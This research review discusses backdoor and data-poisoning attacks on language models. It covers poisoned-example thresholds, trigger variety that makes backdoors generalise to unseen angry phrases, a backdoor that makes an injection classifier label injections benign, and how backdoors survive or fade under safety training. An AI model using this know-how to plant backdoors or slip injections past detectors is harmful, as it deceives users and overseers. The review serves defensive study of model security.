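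*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter language model to make a hidden tool call (an action taken through other software). The training data contained between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. An attempt counted as successful if the hidden call worked at least 90% of the time. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 would have been almost half of the dataset. Success became common from about 1,000.

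As in the earlier work, the number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the data did, but this behaviour took more than ten times as many as switching to German. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether the required number stays constant. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict it. Benign examples still mattered because they kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. If poisoned examples outnumbered them, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

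A small number of poisoned samples can be enough even when the trigger isn't a phrase. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, and with 90 poisoned samples, attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average. The experiment didn't vary the amount of clean data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the least encouraging result for attackers. It tested whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a behaviour in an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked in at least one of 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after all training. At shares of 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Even 0.0005% is three times the share that produced gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter model. But lowering the share in a given dataset also lowers the number of poisoned examples, so this failure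 doesn't show that the share matters rather than the number. Each setting also had only one run.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data were essential, whereas a fixed count of repetitions implies that they make no difference. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned the original model on these lists, sometimes mixed with clean lists it had written for other users without the instruction, and asked the fine-tuned model ordinary questions that mentioned Michael.

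| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Answers in German when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000, trained for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |

Without clean lists for comparison, neither extra passes nor 20 times as many poisoned examples had much effect. With clean lists, the model answered in German when a prompt mentioned Michael but not when it mentioned other names. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every poisoned example contains both the trigger and the same task, the data don't distinguish which of the two goes with the behaviour, and training links the behaviour mostly to the task. Clean examples of the task show that the task isn't responsible.

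The toy model with one trigger gives the same result. If all the poisoned inputs share one carrier, they act as exact duplicates, and the trigger supplies only 0.20 of the required score of 1, however many copies there are. If the carrier is also added on its own with a required score of 0, it can no longer contribute anything, so the trigger has to supply the full score.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then classified 9.8% of patched test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

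These results are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, whose training data always included contrasting examples without the trigger. In pretraining, these were ordinary documents, which continue normally. In the Llama experiments, the researchers matched every poisoned request with a harmful request that had no trigger and received a refusal, so the number of contrasting examples rose with the number of poisoned ones. A fixed number of poisoned examples seems to be enough only when the data already contain such contrasting examples, as a large general dataset usually would.

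Contrast with clean examples didn't make up for having too few poisoned ones. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned examples paired Michael's questions with obsolete bird names, and the researchers measured how often the model then replied in a 19th-century manner. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, did so 77.3% of the time after training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, but only 7.7% of the time with 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size. Unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect by themselves. Contrast wasn't always necessary, however, as Gemma eventually learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned number lists alone, at a rate of 74.0% in one run.

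### Forgetting under clean training

In the phrase classifier, clean training doesn't weaken the association with a trigger that never occurs in clean data. A deep network shares parameters between the trigger and everything else, so clean training can still weaken the association by accident. This should be slow, and in pretraining it was. After Pythia had learned to switch to German almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. Success declined gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poison. Two of the curves crossed, so a backdoor that fades faster at first may last longer. In another run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further loss took many more steps than the one before.

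Fine-tuning erased more of the poisoning's effect. When the poisoned examples all came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning at the end worked well with at least 100 examples, but 20 examples worked only at the beginning. The earlier clean training had evidently made the rule harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. Poisoning at the end also worked much less well if the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it often does in practice.

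Examples that contradict the planted behaviour removed it far more efficiently. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate in Pythia close to zero.

This may help explain why studies disagree about whether backdoors survive safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work by Yiming Zhang and colleagues suggests that gibberish backdoors survive it, while backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests mostly don't. Safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests, which directly counter the second kind of backdoor, but nothing that specifically counters gibberish after a strange phrase. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attack with 0.1% poison also survived,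 working on 22.5% of prompts after training on example answers, 24.2% after training on preferences between answers, and 20.0% after reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for successful attempts.

### Copies of the same text

Research on exact duplicates has mostly concerned recitation and wasted training, not backdoors. Wang and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, who identify duplicated samples as a main cause of memorising whole samples. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy.

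Repeated text can also damage what a model learns from the rest of its data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of a training set 100 times, making it about a tenth of all the text the model saw. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only as well as a model half its size. They suspected the damage is worst when the model can memorise the repeated text but needs much of its capacity to do so.

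Repeating the whole dataset a few times is much less harmful. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as new data, but the benefit of further passes declined. The harm that Hernandez and colleagues observed therefore came from repeating a small part of the data many times.

This evidence doesn't show that copies of one poisoned document would create a backdoor, because a model could learn to reproduce the document without responding to its trigger in other text. It also doesn't rule out effects beyond the copied text.

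### A few presentations of one surprising text

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied how repeating a single text changes a model's other answers. They used 1,320 short texts, most of them written by another language model. The texts ranged from true facts to scrambled words, and each was built around one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. One was a claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on it also gave vermilion as a possible colour of polluted water, sand and human skin.

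In the main experiments, the chosen text took one of the eight places in each batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row, during otherwise ordinary training. The researchers ran a separate experiment for every text. They then measured what they call priming, using prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

priming score = average over test prompts of (keyword's probability after training / keyword's probability before)

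A score of 1 means no change. The score is a ratio, so a word could score high and still be very improbable. But Sun and colleagues also let the models write freely and found that the keywords appeared more often.

The probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training predicted the amount of priming. Priming usually followed when that probability was below about one in 1,000, and there was very little above that level. The pattern held in three families of models, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama. All 110 texts with the same keyword had the same test prompts, so differences in priming among them must come from the texts and not from the keyword's starting probability in the prompts.

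When the text appeared once every 20 batches, the relationship was already clear after three presentations. It also held at other spacings, up to once every 50 batches. Three presentations is far fewer than 250 documents, but Sun and colleagues looked for a shift in probabilities, while Souly and colleagues required a near-complete change in behaviour. At one presentation every 20 batches, the text also made up about one in 160 training examples, a far higher share than in the pretraining attacks.

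Priming was much weaker for prompts on unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs when the training text was about a colour. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it also made the relationship between surprise and priming much weaker. When a model was trained on two texts with different themes at once, each caused about as much priming as it did alone.

To test whether surprise causes priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. The new versions used related words before the keyword, for example calling a banana "bright red-orange" before calling it vermilion. This made the keyword less surprising without changing the claim. Median priming fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. The change in wording could also have reduced priming, but simple paraphrases reduced it less,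 which supports the explanation that surprise causes priming.

The size of the first training step can't explain the threshold. For a word with predicted probability p, the slope of the training error with respect to the word's score is p − 1. That is −0.999 at one in 1,000 and −0.9 at one in ten, so the slopes are nearly the same. A surprising word does keep changing the model's weights for more steps, because its probability must rise further before the model predicts it confidently. If that were the whole explanation, priming should rise as the model learns the text itself. It did in PaLM-2 over the first five steps, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

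They also found, partly by accident, that fitting a text can be separated from spreading its effect. After training, they cancelled the largest 8% of the parameter changes and kept the rest. The models still remembered the text, but median priming fell by 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. Since a single text was enough to cause priming, this is direct evidence that fitting one input shifts predictions on related ones. The shift isn't an unavoidable result of fitting, because most of it can be removed while the memory remains.

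## When the association spreads to new triggers and behaviours

When a network learns a planted rule from a single trigger, the poisoned examples don't determine which features of the trigger matter. If the trigger is an angry sentence, a rule based on those exact words, on swearing or on anger in general would fit the examples equally well. If the attacker plants many different angry sentences, a rule based on one sentence no longer fits them all. How well the attack works on unseen triggers may therefore depend more on the variety of the planted triggers than on how often each one recurs.

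### A toy model with several triggers

A small change to the earlier toy model with one trigger can test this. In that model, each poisoned input was a carrier of length 1 plus a trigger of squared length 0.25, and the model had to give it a score of 1. Now the trigger comes in V variants. Each variant is the sum of a part shared by all variants and a part unique to it, both with squared length 0.125. The carriers and all these parts are at right angles to one another. The attacker spreads k poisoned examples evenly over the variants and gives each example a different carrier.

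The inner product of a poisoned input with itself is 1.25. With another input that has the same variant it is 0.25, and with an input that has a different variant it is 0.125. All the inputs get the same weight a, as before, and the required score of 1 gives

a = 1 / (1 + 0.125k + 0.125k/V)

On a new carrier, the scores are

seen variant: a(0.125k + 0.125k/V)

unseen variant: 0.125ak

| Poisoned examples | Variants in training | Score with a seen variant | Score with an unseen variant |
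|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

Repetition strengthens the rule, but the rule spreads further when the examples include more variants. With one variant, the unseen score is always half the seen score, so no amount of repetition can raise it above 0.5. With ten variants, the ceiling is 0.91, because each variant's own part helps to fit only a tenth of the examples, so training strengthens the shared part more. Going from one variant to ten barely lowers the seen score when there are 100 poisoned examples, but cuts it from 0.71 to 0.58 when there are only ten.

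Making the trigger stronger has the same effect as repeating it more often, because the formulas depend only on the number of examples multiplied by the trigger's squared length. This is consistent with *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), which found that a trigger's size influenced attacks more than the share of poisoned examples did. But as long as the variants share half their squared length, the upper limit stays at 0.5 however long the trigger is.

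### Angry phrases in preference training

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, ran an experiment that comes close to this model. They poisoned preference training, in which a language model learns which of two answers people prefer. In the poisoned pairs, they added angry trigger phrases to violent requests and marked the harmful answer as the better one. The training phrases came from a collection of 4,700, with 560 more for testing. GPT-4.1 wrote the phrases and judged whether the models' answers were harmful. Its judgments matched one researcher's on 98.5% of 200 answers.

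The table gives the share of harmful answers for two of the six models Dutta and colleagues tested. They drew the table's angry phrases at random, and they also tried the fixed token "SUDO" as a trigger. "Unseen" always means new angry phrases, even for the models trained on "SUDO".

| Poisoned share | Triggers in training | OPT-1.3B, seen | OPT-1.3B, unseen | Llama-3.1-8B, seen | Llama-3.1-8B, unseen |
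|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | "SUDO" | 45.0% | 20.0% | 71.0% | 47.8% |
| 1% | One angry phrase | 38.4% | 24.0% | 67.3% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 100 angry phrases | 35.0% | 41.0% | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| 10% | "SUDO" | 81.2% | 32.0% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| 10% | One angry phrase | 81.4% | 32.0% | 79.8% | 53.3% |
| 10% | 2,000 angry phrases | 77.2% | 70.5% | 82.6% | 63.4% |

On OPT-1.3B, using ten times as many poisoned examples, all with the same trigger phrase, more than doubled the attack's success rate on triggers seen in training but raised its success rate on unseen triggers by only 8 points. Spreading the same number of poisoned examples over 2,000 phrases raised success on unseen triggers by another 38.5 points. This second comparison changes how many examples share a trigger while keeping the total number of poisoned examples fixed, which Wang and colleagues' experiments on BERT did not do.

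In all six models and at both poisoned shares, variety raised unseen-trigger success, usually by 6 to 17 points, so the jump on OPT-1.3B was exceptional. Variety lowered seen-trigger success in all six models with 1% poison, but only in OPT-1.3B with 10%. The toy model also predicts that variety lowers seen-trigger success mainly when poisoned examples are scarce. Each figure comes from 200 test prompts, so chance can easily move it by 3 points, and the agreement between models is better evidence than any single difference. When Dutta and colleagues used frightened phrases in two of the models, random variety raised unseen-trigger success by only 4 to 9 points.

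Dutta and colleagues also tested angry phrases about topics that were absent from training. With 2,000 random triggers, four models did about as well on these as on familiar topics, but the two smallest did much worse. Success fell from 70.5% to 31.0% on OPT-1.3B and from 63.0% to 46.0% on Llama-3.2-1B, which is about what a single phrase had achieved on familiar topics. These two models had evidently learned a narrower class than anger in general. They could learn a wider one when the 2,000 phrases were chosen to represent the whole collection, which raised success on new topics to about 80% in both. The range of phrases the triggers cover therefore matters as well as the number of triggers.

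### The point at which more variety hurts

In tests on Llama-3.2-1B with representative phrases, success on unseen triggers peaked at 100 different triggers with a 1% poisoning rate and at 2,000 with a 10% rate, then declined as more triggers were added. Each trigger occurred about four times at the first peak and about twice at the second.

Dutta and colleagues interpret the peak as a sign that some repetition is necessary. They propose that repeated exposure makes the model memorise the association between triggers and harmful answers more firmly, which helps it generalise to the rest of the class. They cite Feldman, Arpit and colleagues, and Manoj and Blum in support. None of those papers tested whether a rule spreads to triggers absent from training, so they support the general idea but not this application of it.

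For a fixed number of poisoned examples, the toy model's unseen score keeps rising until every example has its own variant, so the model doesn't predict a peak, possibly because its features are fixed. A real network may need to see a phrase several times before it represents the phrase in a way that connects it with others, which would support Dutta and colleagues' account.

The choice of triggers could also produce a peak. Dutta and colleagues picked the most typical phrases from a collection of 4,700, so the phrases they added later must have been less typical. Random phrases would separate the two explanations, because they don't become less typical as more are drawn. But the comparisons with random phrases tested only one number of phrases above 1 at each poisoned share, which isn't enough to reveal a peak.

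### How much of the effect comes from the trigger

Training on "SUDO", which has nothing to do with anger, led to about as many harmful answers with unseen angry phrases as training on a single angry phrase did. With 10% poison, OPT-1.3B answered 32.0% of violent prompts harmfully when an unseen angry phrase followed, whichever of the two triggers it had trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 51.2% after training on "SUDO" and 53.3% after training on one angry phrase. So most of the harmful answers after training on one angry phrase probably didn't come from any resemblance between that phrase and the new ones. Training on many harmful answers may have made the models less likely to refuse violent requests, or the models may have answered some of them harmfully even before poisoning.

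Testing whether unseen triggers cause harmful answers requires knowing the rate of harmful answers to the same violent prompts with no trigger. The nearest measure that Dutta and colleagues report is a rate of unintended harm over 200 prompts, made up of 50 violent requests without a trigger and 150 requests for ordinary help, some with triggers. For OPT-1.3B with one angry phrase and 10% poison, this rate was 14.0%, or 28 harmful answers. The no-trigger rate for violent requests could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the 28 were answers to violent requests, to 56%, if all were, which is higher than the 32.0% success rate with unseen triggers.

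Another of their tests comes a little closer. They first sent each violent request without a trigger and, if the model refused, added an angry remark as the next message, with up to three attempts. The model gave a harmful answer within three attempts 75% of the time, which is about 37% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The model had already refused all these requests, so the angry remark may well have caused it to comply. But a calm remark might have worked too, since any second attempt gives the model another chance to comply.

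The evidence that variety spreads the rule is stronger, because general loosening should affect a model trained on "SUDO" about as much as one trained on 2,000 phrases. Both were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, and their rates of unintended harm were almost equal (17.0% and 17.3% on OPT-1.3B, 28.0% and 28.1% on Llama-3.1-8B). But their success rates on unseen triggers differed by 38.5 percentage points on OPT-1.3B and 12.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. The most plausible explanation for those differences is that the 2,000 phrases all express anger.

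*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) defines a measure that would settle most of these doubts. For the rate of unwanted behaviour, it takes

(trained model with trigger − trained model with neutral prompt) − (original model with trigger − original model with neutral prompt)

The first bracket removes general loosening, and the second removes any effect the trigger had before training. In one of the study's experiments, the original model already wrote more poetically under certain prompts, and training increased this only slightly. The uncorrected figure would therefore have overstated the backdoor's effect.

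### Shared tokens instead of shared structure

An association trained on a single trigger can still spread to many new triggers if they contain whichever feature the network learned to respond to. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to classify prompts as benign or as injections (texts that try to override a model's instructions). The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to one of the numbered documents that describe how the internet works. Lelle put it in front of up to 50 injections, labelled them benign and added them to 546 ordinary training examples.

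Lelle expected the model to learn the trigger's structure, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, and tested 42 prefixes in ten categories. The table gives the share of injections the model classified as benign in six of those categories.

| Prefix | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| New RFC references with a section | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
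| RFC references without a section | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other authorities with a section, such as ISO 27001 | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The model had learned to respond to "RFC" and not to the structure. With 50 poisoned examples, other authorities were no more effective as triggers with a section number than without one. The network did not group RFC references with ISO references, though people probably would, since both are technical citations.

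This experiment also supports the idea that repetition can widen a class. In the toy model with one variant, unseen success is always half of seen success. But in Lelle's results, new RFC references were 49% as effective as the trained trigger after 20 poisoned examples and 96% as effective after 50, although the trigger never varied. Lelle suggests that the model first stores something close to the literal phrase and then reorganises around the shared token as the training signal gets stronger.

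A simpler explanation is that a classifier changes its answer when a score crosses a threshold, so a strong enough rule may flip nearly every prompt even at half strength. Measuring the probability of "benign" instead of the final answer would help distinguish the two explanations. The table also shows only selected adapters (the small sets of added weights that hold the fine-tuning). With 20 poisoned examples, success on the trained trigger varied considerably between random seeds.

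The pretrained model influences which feature becomes the cue. When Lelle repeated the attack on Llama 3.2 1B, the cue was the word "per". Prefixes that began with a lowercase "per" worked 90% of the time and others only 5%, and even a random rare phrase worked if it started with "per". Both models had learned from the same trigger, but it didn't determine whether "per" or "RFC" mattered, and the models came to rely on different words.

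The trigger's wording also affects how far the rule spreads. When the trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X", Qwen learned to respond to a combination of several tokens. The trigger still worked with a different verb or ending but not with a change of case, and the rule did not spread to any of the other categories. The trained phrase also worked less often, averaging 79% over three runs with 25 poisoned examples, compared with 100% for the RFC trigger.

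### How a network represents a trigger

Some variants of a trigger can work even when training included only one version, because of how the model represents the trigger internally. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) switches the model's output from English to French.

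The phrase worked 98.9% of the time with its words in their original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Completely reversing the words reduced success to 69.8%. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries removed the effect that Kulumba and colleagues had traced inside the network.

They explain this with a two-step process in the network's early layers. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, first combine the tokens of each word and then add the three words together at the last position. The first step depends on the order of tokens within a word, but the second is roughly a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of the words. About ten heads contribute, and none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

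In most of the middle layers, classifiers trained to tell French from English don't detect the trigger's signal, but disrupting the signal there stops the model from switching to French. The last layer turns the signal into French words. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the model's usual representation of French, but they note that this representation is poorly defined in those layers.

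According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), backdoors learned during pretraining may use a model's normal mechanisms instead of creating their own. Kulumba and colleagues agree about the last layer, which handles the trigger's signal and natural French in the same way. If a trigger activates mechanisms that already produce a range of behaviour, it could have effects that no poisoned example showed.

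### New behaviours

In the experiments where Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, the association also spread to new behaviours. Number lists led to answers in German, and obsolete bird names led to a 19th-century manner.

Each new behaviour must already have been linked to something in the poisoned examples. The link is easy to guess for the bird names, because most texts that use obsolete names are old and have other old-fashioned features. A model trained on many such texts can raise the probability of the whole style at once. The link between the number lists and German is harder to see, though the same model had written the lists while instructed to use German.

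Betley and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "inductive backdoor" in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes an inductive backdoor as a broad association that generalises beyond the triggers in training, even to unrelated questions. The 2026 study found internal features that several other kinds of backdoor share and that seem to switch the model between modes of behaviour. These features did not capture an inductive backdoor that the researchers recreated in Qwen3-8B. This result is evidence against a single mechanism for all backdoors, but it comes from one recreation in one model and doesn't establish which mechanism the inductive backdoor uses.

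Spread between domains can be fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a fine-tuned model adopts a persona in the domain it trained on with how often it does so elsewhere. The relationship often has the form

z(rate elsewhere) = a + b × z(rate in the training domain)

where z converts a rate into the matching point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of a = −1 and b = 1, a rate of 50% in training would go with 16% elsewhere, and 98% with 85%. Under such a rule, a behaviour that looks contained while it is weak can appear almost everywhere once it is strong.

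Weight decay and fine-tuning with fewer adjustable parameters largely preserved this relationship, so they reduced the spread mainly by reducing what the model learned. Sun and colleagues reduced the spread without erasing what the models had learned, but they did so by editing the parameter changes after training, so the two results don't conflict. The slope b did depend on which layers the fine-tuning changed, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* leaves open why.

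### Removing one backdoor weakens others

If several backdoors share an internal mechanism, removing one should affect the others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested this in six models from three families (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026). Each model had up to eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three rare words. The planted behaviours were switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing only in capitals or only in lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

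To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text, inserting that backdoor's trigger in 1% of the samples and leaving the normal continuation unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. The same training without triggers had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the suppression.

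The two fixed sentences were an exception in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the other backdoors left them almost intact, but removing them weakened some of the others. In Gaperon-8B, removing a language backdoor learned in pretraining weakened the lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had planted later, so removing a backdoor from one stage of training can weaken one from another stage.

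All the triggers consisted of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models might simply have learned to ignore strange phrases of that kind. This may be part of the explanation, but the triggers for the fixed sentences had the same form and kept working, so the behaviour a trigger produces must matter too.

They also measured how each removal changed the activity of the network's components. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when it changed the network in much the same way as removing the other backdoor directly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the difference in these changes and the other backdoor's remaining success averaged 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this correlation is expected from the method, because they compared the networks on inputs that contained the other backdoor's trigger, and two networks that both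 ignore a trigger are likely to process it in similar ways.

These results are about the spread of unlearning. Bouger and colleagues planted their own backdoors together, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning one backdoor makes another easier to learn or produces a behaviour that nobody planted.

### What decides the width of the class

The removal data paired a trigger with normal text, and examples of this kind can also limit a backdoor from the start. In the toy model, suppose that the attacker plants V variants of the trigger and that the clean data contain M other variants with the normal outcome, a score of 0. Each variant occurs with so many carriers that the carriers themselves get almost no credit. If the shared part contributes a score of p, each planted variant's own part must supply 1 − p, and each clean variant's own part must supply −p. The shortest weight vector is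 the one that minimises

p² + V(1 − p)² + Mp²

and the solution is

p = V / (V + M + 1)

The part unique to an unseen variant has no weight, so the variant's score equals p. This score is 0.5 with one planted variant and no clean ones, and adding ten clean variants reduces it to 0.08. With ten planted and ten clean variants, the score is 0.48, so the clean variants largely cancel the effect of planting more variants.

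Clarke and colleagues' number-list experiment fits this pattern, since the clean lists were for other users and the German answers appeared only with Michael's name. Lelle's poisoned training set had no added examples of other RFC references with the correct label. Adding them would be an easy experiment, and the toy model predicts that it would confine the rule to RFC 8472, or at least to a much narrower class than all RFCs.

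How much the variants have in common is an assumption in the toy model, but in a real network it depends on what the network learned before. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides causal evidence for this. The researchers fine-tuned language models in two stages, using prefixes that each put the model into a particular persona. They first trained a model under one prefix to answer as it would under another, then taught it something new under a third. The first stage always made what the model learned in the second spread more widely to other prefixes. In the case they examined most closely, it also moved the model's internal representation of the third prefix closer to that of its default persona.

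They also brought a prefix and the default persona closer together by training on unrelated web text, and got the same result. Like a trigger, a prefix is a cue for a model to behave in a certain way. So the same poisoned examples could produce a narrow backdoor in one model and a broad one in another that has learned to treat the relevant cues as similar.
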